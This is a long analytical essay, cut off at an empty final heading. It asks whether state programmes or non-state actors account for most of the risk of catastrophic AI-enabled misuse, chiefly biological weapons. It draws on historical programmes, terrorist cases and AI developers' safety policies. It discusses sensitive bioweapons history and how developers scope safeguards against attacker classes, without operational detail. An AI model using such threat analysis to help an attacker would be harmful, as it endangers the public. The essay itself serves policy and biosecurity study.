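# Whether states or non-state groups account for most of the risk of catastrophic AI-enabled misuse

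## What it means for one kind of attacker to dominate the risk

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause death or destruction on a very large scale. The attackers could be scientists in a government weapons programme, members of a terrorist organisation, or one person working alone, and analysts disagree about which of them accounts for most of the danger. Some point to governments, which have the laboratories, staff and money. Others point to terrorists and lone attackers, who may have little to fear from retaliation and might get from AI the expertise they have so far lacked. Still others think the answer depends on the weapon and the number of deaths.

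Most of the argument concerns biological weapons. Righetti (2025) gives one reason in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*: germs that spread from person to person are more likely than most other threats to kill more than 100,000 people.

### The attackers

A lone actor is one person, or a cell of up to five, acting without direction from any organisation or state. Righetti, who uses the term "lone wolf", gives as examples Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Omar Mateen, who was inspired by jihadist ideas but had no formal link with the Islamic State group. Someone who shares an organisation's ideology still counts as a lone actor if they don't take its orders.

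An organised group is larger and has its own leadership, and no government directs it. One example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. A state-backed group also has its own leadership but takes money, shelter or materials from a government. A state programme is weapons work that a government runs, funds or directs. "Non-state actor" covers everyone who does not act under a government's direction. Some writers also single out omnicidal actors, people who want to kill all or most of humanity. That label describes a motive, so it could in principle apply to a member of any class.

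These classes sort attackers by who gives the orders, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. Righetti's table sorts them by size and budget. Individuals, with or without doctorates, have $10,000 to $1 million. A group with up to tens of relevant PhDs has $1 million to $100 million. Above that are teams with $10 million to $1 billion, "plausibly" with state affiliation, and world-class teams with $100 million to $10 billion, "likely" with it. These budget ranges overlap, and so has actual spending by states and non-state groups. By the estimates Righetti collects, South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme and Iraq about $80 million, while Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds. The United States spent $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. A rich cult can therefore resemble a poor state, and a claim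 about "states" may apply to only two or three of them.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

The literature has no agreed threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that global catastrophic risks have no single crisp definition, and the figures in use vary widely.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets the lowest threshold, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Righetti sets the threshold for an epidemic at 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen. COVID-19 and the 2009 swine flu meet it, but the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States do not.

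Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI developer's voluntary safety framework, reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, without setting a numerical threshold. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is COVID-19, which caused an estimated death toll of nearly 29 million. Other work uses 100,000 deaths or 1% of humanity. Forecasting tournaments have asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and about extinction, which one tournament defined as a population below 5,000. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, roughly 16 million times the Californian figure.

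### Three different questions

One kind of attacker can dominate the risk in at least three senses. It can contribute most to the total risk, meaning all the harm expected from misuse in a world with AI. It can contribute most to the risk that AI adds. Or it can be the most likely to attack at all. People switch between these senses without noticing, though a different kind of attacker can dominate in each.

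The example below uses invented numbers for a world with three classes of attacker. The expected deaths per year are the attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the deaths per success.

| Class | Attempts per year | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year without AI | Expected deaths per year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
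| Lone actors | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Organised groups | 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 1 million | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| State programmes | 0.0002 | 50% | 55% | 100 million | 10,000 | 11,000 |

State programmes dominate the total risk here, with 11,000 of about 16,000 expected deaths a year, or 69%. Organised groups dominate the risk that AI adds, with 4,000 of the 5,010 extra expected deaths, because AI multiplies their chance of success by five and each success kills a million people. Lone actors make 99% of the attempts but add almost nothing to either total.

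The example also shows why the size of the help that AI gives is a poor stand-in for added risk. AI doubles the lone actors' chance of success and improves the states' chance by only a tenth. Yet that tenth adds 1,000 expected deaths, and the doubling adds 10. (The table holds the number of attempts fixed, which is a simplification. A tool that makes success likelier may also tempt more people to try, and Righetti's model allows for this.)

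Existing sources answer different questions. Righetti chose to study lone actors partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. This reason concerns only added risk, and Righetti acknowledges that the estimate may be a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI systems. A list of past attacks bears mostly on who is likely to attack. The forum essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* divides up the total risk.

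Added risk also has to be measured against a baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes marginal risk as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach, and warns that the comparison is often hard to set up. The baseline could be a search engine or last year's best model. Anthropic's policy, in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Almost any new release looks harmless compared with last year's best model, even though a long series of such releases can add up to a large change.

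### Why the threshold can reverse the ranking

A class of attackers' share of risk can mean its share of the expected deaths, as above, or its share of the chance that some attack passes a stated threshold. The second measure produces three more answers from the same facts about the invented world.

With AI available, lone actors succeed once in 50 years, organised groups once in 200 years and state programmes once in about 9,000 years. If a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths, all these attacks count, and lone actors cause about 80% of catastrophes. If it means at least 10,000 deaths, lone actors' attacks no longer count, because they kill only 1,000, and organised groups cause 98%. If it means the death of at least 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, state programmes cause all of them. Raising the threshold will generally shift the ranking from attackers who cause frequent small attacks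 to those who cause rare enormous ones. Two analysts who agree about every attacker can therefore disagree about who dominates, because one has in mind a threshold like the Californian law's and the other the collapse of civilisation.

Counting expected deaths avoids the need to choose a threshold, but the total depends heavily on the rarest events, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. If state programmes in the example attacked once in 50,000 years instead of once in 5,000, their expected deaths would fall from 11,000 to 1,100 a year, and organised groups would account for the most expected deaths as well. No historical record is long enough to distinguish between those two rates.

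### Choices of scope that can settle the answer

Some disagreements about how to rank states and non-state groups arise because writers count different events as misuse. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, separate biological attacks, accidents inside weapons programmes and accidents in ordinary research. Everyone counts the attacks as misuse and excludes the research accidents. Accidents inside weapons programmes matter most to the disagreement because they could be counted either way, since the weapon was intended but the deaths were not.

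Counting only attacks that a government orders can greatly change the ranking. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to unauthorised or accidental release, which such a count would exclude. The essay says its breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics", so the figure illustrates how much the definition could matter but is not a measurement. For someone who designs safeguards, including these releases makes more sense, since keeping AI out of a weapons programme would reduce its accidents as well as its attacks.

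Acts of war raise a similar problem. Righetti's examples of deliberate misuse include Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme, which killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, so Righetti counts wartime use. SB 53 partly differs, because its definition leaves out lawful activity of the US federal government, as Goodwin notes. Other definitions could exclude more. If "misuse" meant breaking a developer's terms of service, a government could never commit it with a model it had trained itself. States would most plausibly use such weapons in a conflict, so a definition that excluded war would attribute the risk to non-state actors before anyone had looked at the evidence.

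Some attackers are hard to classify as state or non-state. A government may shelter and pay a militia without knowing about its weapons work. The usual test is whether the state directed the attack, which would make the militia a non-state actor even though the attack might have been impossible without the state. Insiders are even harder to classify. The FBI's suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, worked in a US Army laboratory. Righetti lists him as a lone actor, and Manheim and Lewis class the attack as non-state, but they also point out that the attacker needed access to a research laboratory's samples. If a scientist in a secret weapons programme carried out a similar attack with a contagious agent, an analyst could attribute the deaths to either a state or a non-state actor.

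Harm that AI systems cause on their own initiative is not misuse, because misuse requires a human attacker. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* also sets such systems aside, but acknowledges that they might end up posing more risk than every category of human attacker.

### The historical record

States ran the large biological weapons programmes, the Soviet Union's above all, while biological terrorism has been rare and has killed few people. Among the 71 incidents that Manheim and Lewis collected, Rhodesia's use of anthrax in the late 1970s infected thousands and killed at least 82, and the 1979 leak of anthrax from the Soviet weapons programme at Sverdlovsk killed more than 100. Among non-state attacks, a 1993 anthrax attack in Tokyo failed, and the American anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. According to the essay *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*,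 no biological attack by an individual or small group has killed more, but the essay predicts far worse as attacks come to require less skill and money. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes repeated non-state attempts with limited success. Manheim and Lewis's list is certainly incomplete, since governments have strong reasons to hide both attacks and accidents. It also provides little evidence about catastrophes, since none of the deliberate attacks with a known toll killed close to 10,000 people, and the one incident that infected millions, the influenza of 1977–78, is listed as an accident from a programme of unclear type.

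### Who needs the ranking

To decide where to focus their efforts, governments need to know which kind of attacker poses most of the risk. If most of it comes from poorly resourced attackers, screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting guardrails on AI models are good uses of effort. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* recommends both for this reason. If most of it comes from state programmes, verifying that countries comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, deserves more attention.

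AI developers face this question more directly, because they design each safeguard with some attacker in mind. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from twelve developers' safety policies, as they stood in April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the descriptions range from someone "with only introductory biology experience" (G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates) to "a group with extensive resources" (Meta). Some policies, including Nvidia's and Cohere's, describe no attacker. None of the descriptions for these weapons names a government, though Google DeepMind's policy mentions state actors under cyberattacks.

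Anthropic has extended its policies to cover stronger attackers as models improve. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required protection against non-state adversaries once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). Zhang reports that by February 2026 it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 gave such programmes that level of help. The version in force since July 2026 recommends that developers make a strong case for safety against progressively stronger attackers: individuals and small teams, then well-resourced teams, and finally, once AI can automate research in key fields, teams backed by top-tier states.

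How much protection a developer needs at each stage depends on how much risk the remaining attackers pose. Google DeepMind reasons, in a policy Zhang quotes, that the attackers who would gain the most help with these weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal a model as well as a cybercrime syndicate could. (The comparison comes from the research organisation RAND, which ranks thieves of AI models in five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions.) This is a reasonable argument about who gains the most help, but it justifies lighter security only if state programmes, which could steal the model, add little to the risk when they have it. In the invented world above, state programmes gained the least help in proportion and still added a fifth of the extra deaths.

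## The case that non-state actors dominate

People who think non-state actors account for most of the risk usually accept that terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. Their claim is about a world in which AI has made such weapons far easier to get. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who works on biosecurity at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes this case most explicitly. The post covers catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, excludes those caused by AI systems acting on their own, and gives a guess of how much of the remaining risk comes from each source.

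| Source of risk | Range | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors | 65–95% | about 80% |
| State programmes | 5–25% | about 15% |
| Accidents by well-intentioned scientists | 1–10% | about 5% |

The author warns against taking these numbers too literally and calls them far more uncertain than the estimates in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, which could draw on physical facts such as the few routes by which a germ can enter the body. Part I is about existential catastrophe, and the author expects its estimates to be fairly similar for any biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people. The series therefore does not address much smaller attacks, such as one that killed 10,000 people.

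Even so, the guess favours non-state actors by a wide margin. At the ends of the ranges least favourable to this view, they still contribute 2.6 times as much risk as state programmes (65% against 25%). The gap is wider for deliberate attacks, because the author attributes most of the states' share to releases that no government ordered. On the best guesses, deliberate state attacks make up less than 3% of the total risk. Scientists' accidents get a small share because the author thinks a doomsday weapon would take malice and careful design. The exception is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which some scientists were hoping to make eventually for benign reasons.

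In the previous section's hypothetical world, states accounted for all the risk once the threshold was raised to 1% of humanity, because only they could kill that many people. The post rejects that premise, arguing that with enough help from AI, a small group could kill as many people as a superpower's weapons programme could.

### How a few malicious people could matter so much

The argument starts from the claim that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they could. The difficulty of the technology has stopped them, so the small number of past attacks is weak evidence of what they would do with better tools. AI may remove that difficulty, and these people, unlike governments, don't respond to threats of retaliation.

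The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". He argues from the law of large numbers that such actors exist. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or even curiosity, and there are billions of people.

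Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release a pandemic weapon if able to, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion. If 30,000 people have the necessary skills, and skill is unrelated to malice, the expected number of people both willing and able to do it is 0.003. If AI gives those skills to 100 million people, the expected number rises to ten, a more than 3,000-fold increase without anyone becoming more malicious.

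The same reasoning makes states look safer. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and a disposition found in one actor in a million will almost certainly be missing from a group of nine. Bostrom thinks powerful actors become dangerous when ordinary motives push them towards destruction, for example when each side in a crisis fears that the other will strike first. His point about rare dispositions underlies the non-state view, but he doesn't endorse its conclusion. He treats the danger from powerful actors as a separate vulnerability, doesn't rank it against the danger from individuals, and leaves open whether any technology will make devastation the default.

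Bostrom also explains why biology matters so much to this argument. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist organisation would be much more dangerous. If the same team could spend the year producing a biological agent able to kill billions, only one team would have to succeed, and he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

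Deterrence fails almost by definition against what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", because these people would attack even if it ruined them. It might still work on some of the others whose motives he lists, such as extortionists, who generally want to survive to collect the money. The group that can't be deterred is therefore smaller than the group that might want such a weapon, but nobody knows by how much.

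### Skill and malice may rarely go together

My invented numbers would overstate the present risk if skilled people were less likely than others to be malicious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suspects that they are. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a person who could release a plague today as someone with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people seldom want to kill strangers, while a disturbed loner who does can carry out a school shooting but not a biological attack. Amodei worries that AI will give the loner a virologist's abilities without the training and temperament that now tend to come with them.

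One apparent problem with this argument is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if attacks are hard, the people who succeed must be capable, even if capable people are less inclined to try. He points to crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings, as a sign of what would happen if attacks became easier. His reply explains why the education of known terrorists doesn't refute him, but it doesn't establish how many less able people would attack if they had a better weapon. That has to come from estimates of how many people would try in a given year, such as Righetti's.

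Amodei still worries about states, but mainly about what they might do to seize power. Taking over a country or the world requires more strength than everyone else has, so the strongest actors pose the greatest risk of it. Destruction requires only that attack be much easier than defence, because the defender must then stop every attacker. Most attackers will be small, which is a good reason to think that small actors would make most of the attempts. But concluding that they would also cause most of the deaths requires assuming that their attacks could be about as lethal as a state's.

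In June 2026, Amodei and leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons and asking for more safeguards, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But someone can share their concern and still believe that governments are the main threat.

### Who would want to destroy humanity

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), who both study terrorists' use of unconventional weapons, looked for motives that could lead a non-state actor to seek human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They consider it almost certain that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful of individuals will decide that exterminating humanity solves some problem of theirs, whether because of extreme depression, delusional instructions or a private belief system that makes sense only to them.

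An individual would currently find it much harder than a group to cause destruction on this scale, but the members of a group generally need to want the same thing. People join extremist movements for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and thrill-seeking, few of which would lead them to accept the end of the world. A group would need a shared ideology to accept it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman identified three plausible candidates.

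The most familiar motive is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. This belief has been called cathartic utopianism, and it has been found in apocalyptic strains of Christianity and of Sunni and Shia jihadism, in new religious movements, and in some groups that expect salvation from extraterrestrials. Most of these believers are harmless because they are content to wait for God or extraterrestrials to act. The danger comes from the minority who think they must start the destruction themselves.

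Extreme environmentalists may want to wipe out humanity for the sake of other species. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humans as an alien species and a cancer, and in 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* published a call for research into a virus that would kill only people. Others in this tradition have had more limited aims. Ted Kaczynski would have been satisfied with the end of industrial civilisation. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it could not have used a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable.

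The remaining candidate is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about minimising suffering and that happiness carries no weight against it. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this could justify a "benevolent world-exploder", who ends all suffering by painlessly ending all life. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted the idea as its programme.

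The need for a shared ideology currently limits the number of potential attackers, but this limit may not last, because it depends on one person being unable to do the work alone. Colleagues give a would-be attacker expertise, labour and someone to check for mistakes. If an AI system supplied enough of these, a person with a purely private reason for ending the world could act on it without converting anybody. The pool of potential attackers would then grow from the members of a few sects to anyone with a sufficiently destructive motive. Whether AI can replace colleagues in laboratory work is disputed.

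### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides of the argument rely on the case of Aum Shinrikyo, which had the motive, a great deal of money and at least one trained specialist. It began as a religious organisation, but its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult stood for Japan's parliament and lost. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, it then turned to violence and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with a device for causing earthquakes.

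Aum Shinrikyo's weapons budget rivalled that of a small national programme, and one of its members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. (Amodei mistakenly calls him the cult's leader.) Endo tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola. The cult's anthrax attacks in 1993 failed so completely that the authorities recognised them only after the police began investigating its release of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The sarin attack killed 13 people by Kallenborn and Ackerman's count and 14 by Amodei's, and injured many more.

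Those who think non-state actors dominate take the Aum case to show that the group was held back by a lack of ability. Bostrom thinks that both Aum and al-Qaeda, which also sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them. Amodei infers from Endo's failure that even a trained virologist lacked the necessary expertise and resources in 1995. He argues that the bar is now substantially lower and that AI could lower it further.

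Sceptics take the same failure as a sign of how hard biological attacks are to carry out. A cult with tens of millions of dollars and years to work had killed nobody with a biological weapon. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) adds that a successful attack in 1993 would have infected hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, which is terrible but far below any threshold for a global catastrophe. The paper also mocks the idea of a "biohacker" who designs, grows and spreads a new pathogen from a suburban garage without falling ill or making the neighbours suspicious.

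I think the Aum Shinrikyo case is strong evidence that an organised, well-funded group can want to cause mass death. It is much weaker evidence about what AI would change, because Aum lacked practical competence despite having a trained specialist, and we can't tell whether advice from an AI would have made up for that. Aum's aims also complicate the lesson, since its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to set off an apocalyptic war and the cult might have been satisfied with an attack that provoked governments into doing most of the killing.

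### Most extremists have little use for these weapons

Making biological attacks easier should make them common if difficulty is the only reason they are rare, but they might also be rare because few attackers want to carry them out. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away with both explanations: biological weapons are hard to make, and they are bad weapons. AI might make them easier to produce without making them better weapons.

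Terrorism research gives some reasons for extremists' lack of interest in biological weapons. They might want such a weapon to mobilise supporters, or to intimidate, exhaust or destroy an enemy. Guns and bombs are better suited to mobilising and intimidating because they are easier to get and less likely to turn the public against their users. Only groups that want to exhaust or destroy their enemies have a strong reason to switch to biological weapons as the technical barriers fall.

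The historical record is consistent with this. In CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022), Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek counted 38 biological attacks among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, or fewer than one in 5,000. They judged that the experience of COVID-19 might push apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, far-right extremists and Islamist extremists towards biological weapons, while discouraging most other groups. A group with limited aims has to worry that a contagious disease will kill its own supporters and that the survivors will abandon it. Lone attackers with personal grudges or delusions account for about 17% of recorded incidents in one database of biological terrorism, and they have also tended to attack individuals rather than try to start a pandemic.

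Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people may not choose to carry out the attacks AI makes possible. Biological attacks may infect the attacker, are hard to aim at a chosen target, and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Even with AI guiding every step, an attack might take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. He replies that ideological terrorists are often patient enough, as the 9/11 hijackers were, and that a biological attack motivated by the wish to kill as many people as possible only has to happen once. The kinds of violence people commit also change without new technology. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings later became more common, apparently because killers copied one another.

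I find the objection convincing for ordinary terrorist groups, but much less so for the few people who would want a pandemic. If 99% of extremist organisations have no use for one, the remaining 1% could still account for nearly all the risk. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* adds that attacks are also coming to require less motivation. A plan that takes months of effort tends to deter everyone but fanatics, while less committed people might carry out an easier one. Still, technical difficulty doesn't fully explain why there have been so few biological attacks. Multiplying the number of violent extremists by their future ability to make a biological weapon will overestimate the danger, because most of them would choose a different weapon.

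### Whether a smaller attack would come first

*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* accepts that some people want mass destruction but gives a different reason for doubt. It defines a catastrophe as the death of 10% of humanity, which is about 800 times the toll of an attack that killed a million people. Even that smaller attack would be the deadliest terrorist attack in history, and it would prompt governments to impose surveillance and controls far beyond those of the War on Terror, making another attack much harder. To cause a catastrophe, terrorists would therefore have to become capable of one before anyone had carried out a smaller but still major attack. The paper calls this possible but not very likely.

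This argument is weaker for contagious diseases than for explosives, where the death toll rises fairly steadily with the attacker's skill. An outbreak may kill a few people or millions depending on whether it spreads, so the first successful attack could also be the worst. Governments also can't react to attacks they don't notice, and Aum's anthrax attacks went unrecognised for about two years.

A conspicuous attack could also encourage imitators. Bostrom expects a form of mass destruction to become more attractive once somebody has used it, and Amodei's account of fashions in murder supports this. The number of further attacks would depend on whether governments could restrict the technology faster than the idea spread. They would have a good chance of doing so if attackers still needed specialised supplies from a few companies, but a poor one if the tools were already widely available.

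### An unlikely event can still be mostly one group's doing

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They think a direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor. Their conclusion is compatible with the forum post's 65–95% estimate, because they are judging how likely such a catastrophe is, while the estimate is about who would be responsible for it. If non-state actors had a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing one and states had a one in 500,000 chance, the catastrophe would be extremely unlikely, but non-state actors would still account for five-sixths of the risk.

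The disagreement is over timing. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 about what terrorists could do then and in the following years, and they acknowledged that AI might lower the barriers considerably. The forum post already assumes substantial help from AI. Someone who expects the practical difficulties to last for decades should give non-state actors a much smaller share than 80%, since state programmes can already employ the specialists whom Aum could not replace.

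## The case that states dominate

People who think states account for most of the risk argue that a biological weapon able to kill millions takes trained staff, specialised buildings and years of trial and error, and that so far only governments have brought all of these together. They expect AI to help most those who already have these resources. The view has no standard statement like the forum post's table of percentages, and some of the writers who supply its best arguments had a narrower aim, such as showing that officials exaggerate the threat from terrorists.

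### What the spending figures show

The budgets Righetti collects include $35 billion for the Soviet Union, $700 million for the United States and $60 million for Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet budget is nearly 600 times Aum's, and the American budget is about 12 times Aum's. These ratios are rough because the programmes ran in different decades. The American programme lasted from 1943 to 1969, and American consumer prices rose more than fivefold between the mid-1950s and the mid-1990s, when Aum was active. If the $700 million is a total of what the government spent at the time, unadjusted for inflation, it is worth about $4 billion in 1995 prices, or some 65 times Aum's budget.

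The Soviet figure is even less certain. Soviet planners set prices by decree and the rouble had no market exchange rate, so any total in dollars is partly a guess at what similar work would have cost elsewhere. If that total is ten times too high, the Soviet Union still outspent the cult by more than 50 to one, even though the cult's total includes its chemical and nuclear efforts.

Adjusting for inflation changes the budgets of Iraq and South Africa much less, because their programmes ran in the 1980s and early 1990s, so those budgets stay close to the cult's. The argument from money therefore rests on a few very large programmes.

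A government has some advantages that its budget doesn't show. A ministry can keep a project going for decades, move scientists into it from other institutes and test its products on land that it controls. It also doesn't have to hide from its own police, whereas police raids in March 1995 ended Aum's weapons work. A small state programme may therefore get more for its money than a cult with the same budget.

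### The Soviet programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the main reason for taking the largest states so seriously. The Soviet military began the work in the 1920s. The government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme instead of ending it, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's biological work depended on a small team.

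Western intelligence agencies suspected the programme but badly underestimated it. They learned its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued in breach of the treaty. The Soviet government had concealed the extent of an enormous weapons programme for most of two decades, even though its rivals were looking for it.

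The Soviet work on smallpox matters most to who could cause a catastrophe. Smallpox passes from person to person, and it killed about three in ten unvaccinated people who caught it. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed the campaign that eventually eradicated the disease, and it donated large amounts of vaccine. Meanwhile, its military went on developing smallpox as a weapon. According to Alibek's memoir *Biohazard* (1999), the armed forces kept a stockpile measured in tons for use in an all-out war with the United States. Historians dispute some of Alibek's claims, but not that the military worked on smallpox. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and countries stopped vaccinating, the number of people without immunity grew every year.

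This history weakens a common argument that states are relatively safe because generals want only weapons they can aim. A contagious disease may spread back across the front line or the border and kill the attacker's own people (blowback). By Alibek's account, Soviet planners took this problem seriously but still kept contagious weapons. They preferred non-contagious agents for battlefields near their own troops and reserved contagious ones for distant cities. They apparently trusted distance to protect them, but air travel made that protection unreliable, because a person can feel well for a week or more after catching smallpox.

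Of the two largest biological weapons programmes of the Cold War, only the Soviet one is known to have prepared a contagious weapon on a large scale, and one example can't establish that most governments would do the same. The American programme, which President Richard Nixon ended in 1969, concentrated on agents that spread poorly between people. A future programme modelled on it could still kill a great many people, but would be much less likely to kill 1% of humanity.

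### Skill that an organisation has to keep

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that money and equipment achieve little without an organisation that can build and retain skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that can't be fully written down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. A programme keeps this knowledge only if its staff stay, work together and tell one another what went wrong. It loses the knowledge when managers split up teams for secrecy or leaders demand quick results. In one of her Soviet examples, a new factory took years to reproduce an anthrax weapon developed at another site, even though it had the documents and some of the experienced staff.

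A terrorist organisation is weak in all these respects. It can't recruit openly, its members have to worry about informers, and an arrest may remove the only person who knows how something works. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley again described hands-on experience as essential to past state programmes in a Guardian article that the Romanian news site Digi24 relayed in October 2026.

The same barriers also held back several governments, which weakens the case that states dominate. Iraq produced large amounts of biological agents but only crude weapons, and South Africa's programme never produced a weapon suited to mass casualties. A government that has signed the treaty has to hide its work from foreign spies and most of its own officials, so it faces some of the same secrecy problems as a terrorist group. Under dictators, scientists who fear for their lives also tend to report success even when they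 have failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument separates a few large, stable programmes from everyone else, including most states.

Other researchers doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that count on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that a determined amateur can master some difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about living agents, which are harder to store and test than chemicals.

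In a newer study, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND examined transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which novices attempted laboratory work with the help of AI. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill wasn't the only thing holding them back. This weakens the case for treating the novices' failure as permanent, because developers can make models more accurate. The study provides less evidence about whether a group could hold together for the years it might take to build a large weapon.

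### Leitenberg's complaint about threat assessments

Some of the evidence for the danger from terrorists may rest on an unstated assumption that they have the abilities of states. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, argued this in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione 2006) summarises it with long quotations. Officials and commentators had begun to call any use of a biological weapon "bioterrorism", whoever was responsible. Leitenberg thought this usage "made it easy to transfer levels of state capability" to terrorists. Within a few years, discussion had moved from incidents with few casualties to "mass casualty" and then "apocalyptic" terrorism, and analysts were imagining unnamed groups that could do genetic engineering.

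He found the same habit in the exercises that the US government and others used to plan for an attack. Atlantic Storm, held in 2005, assumed that terrorists had made a type of smallpox weapon that neither the American nor the Soviet programme had ever achieved. Dark Winter, held in 2001, assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others, when the historical average was three. At the assumed rate, if nothing slowed the outbreak, one case would lead to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection instead of 27.

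Only the complaint about Atlantic Storm helps to compare the threat from states with the threat from terrorists. An inflated rate of transmission makes a smallpox attack look worse whoever carries it out. Leitenberg also pointed out that fewer states had biological weapons programmes than 15 years before, that no state was known to have helped a terrorist group obtain such weapons, and that the government was neglecting natural pandemics. He supports the view that states were far more capable than terrorists, but also that the risk from both was small compared with that of ordinary disease.

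Leitenberg's criticism is still a good test for arguments about AI. An analyst might take a group that exists today, add a powerful AI system and conclude that the group could now do what the Soviet Union did. That is true only if the AI replaces everything the Soviet Union had and the group lacks, including the staff, the test sites and the decades of practice. The forum post's 80% estimate for non-state actors relies on a large assumption of this kind, but the post presents it openly as a claim about what future AI will do, whereas the people Leitenberg criticized made the assumption by changing a word.

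### AI in the hands of people who are already experts

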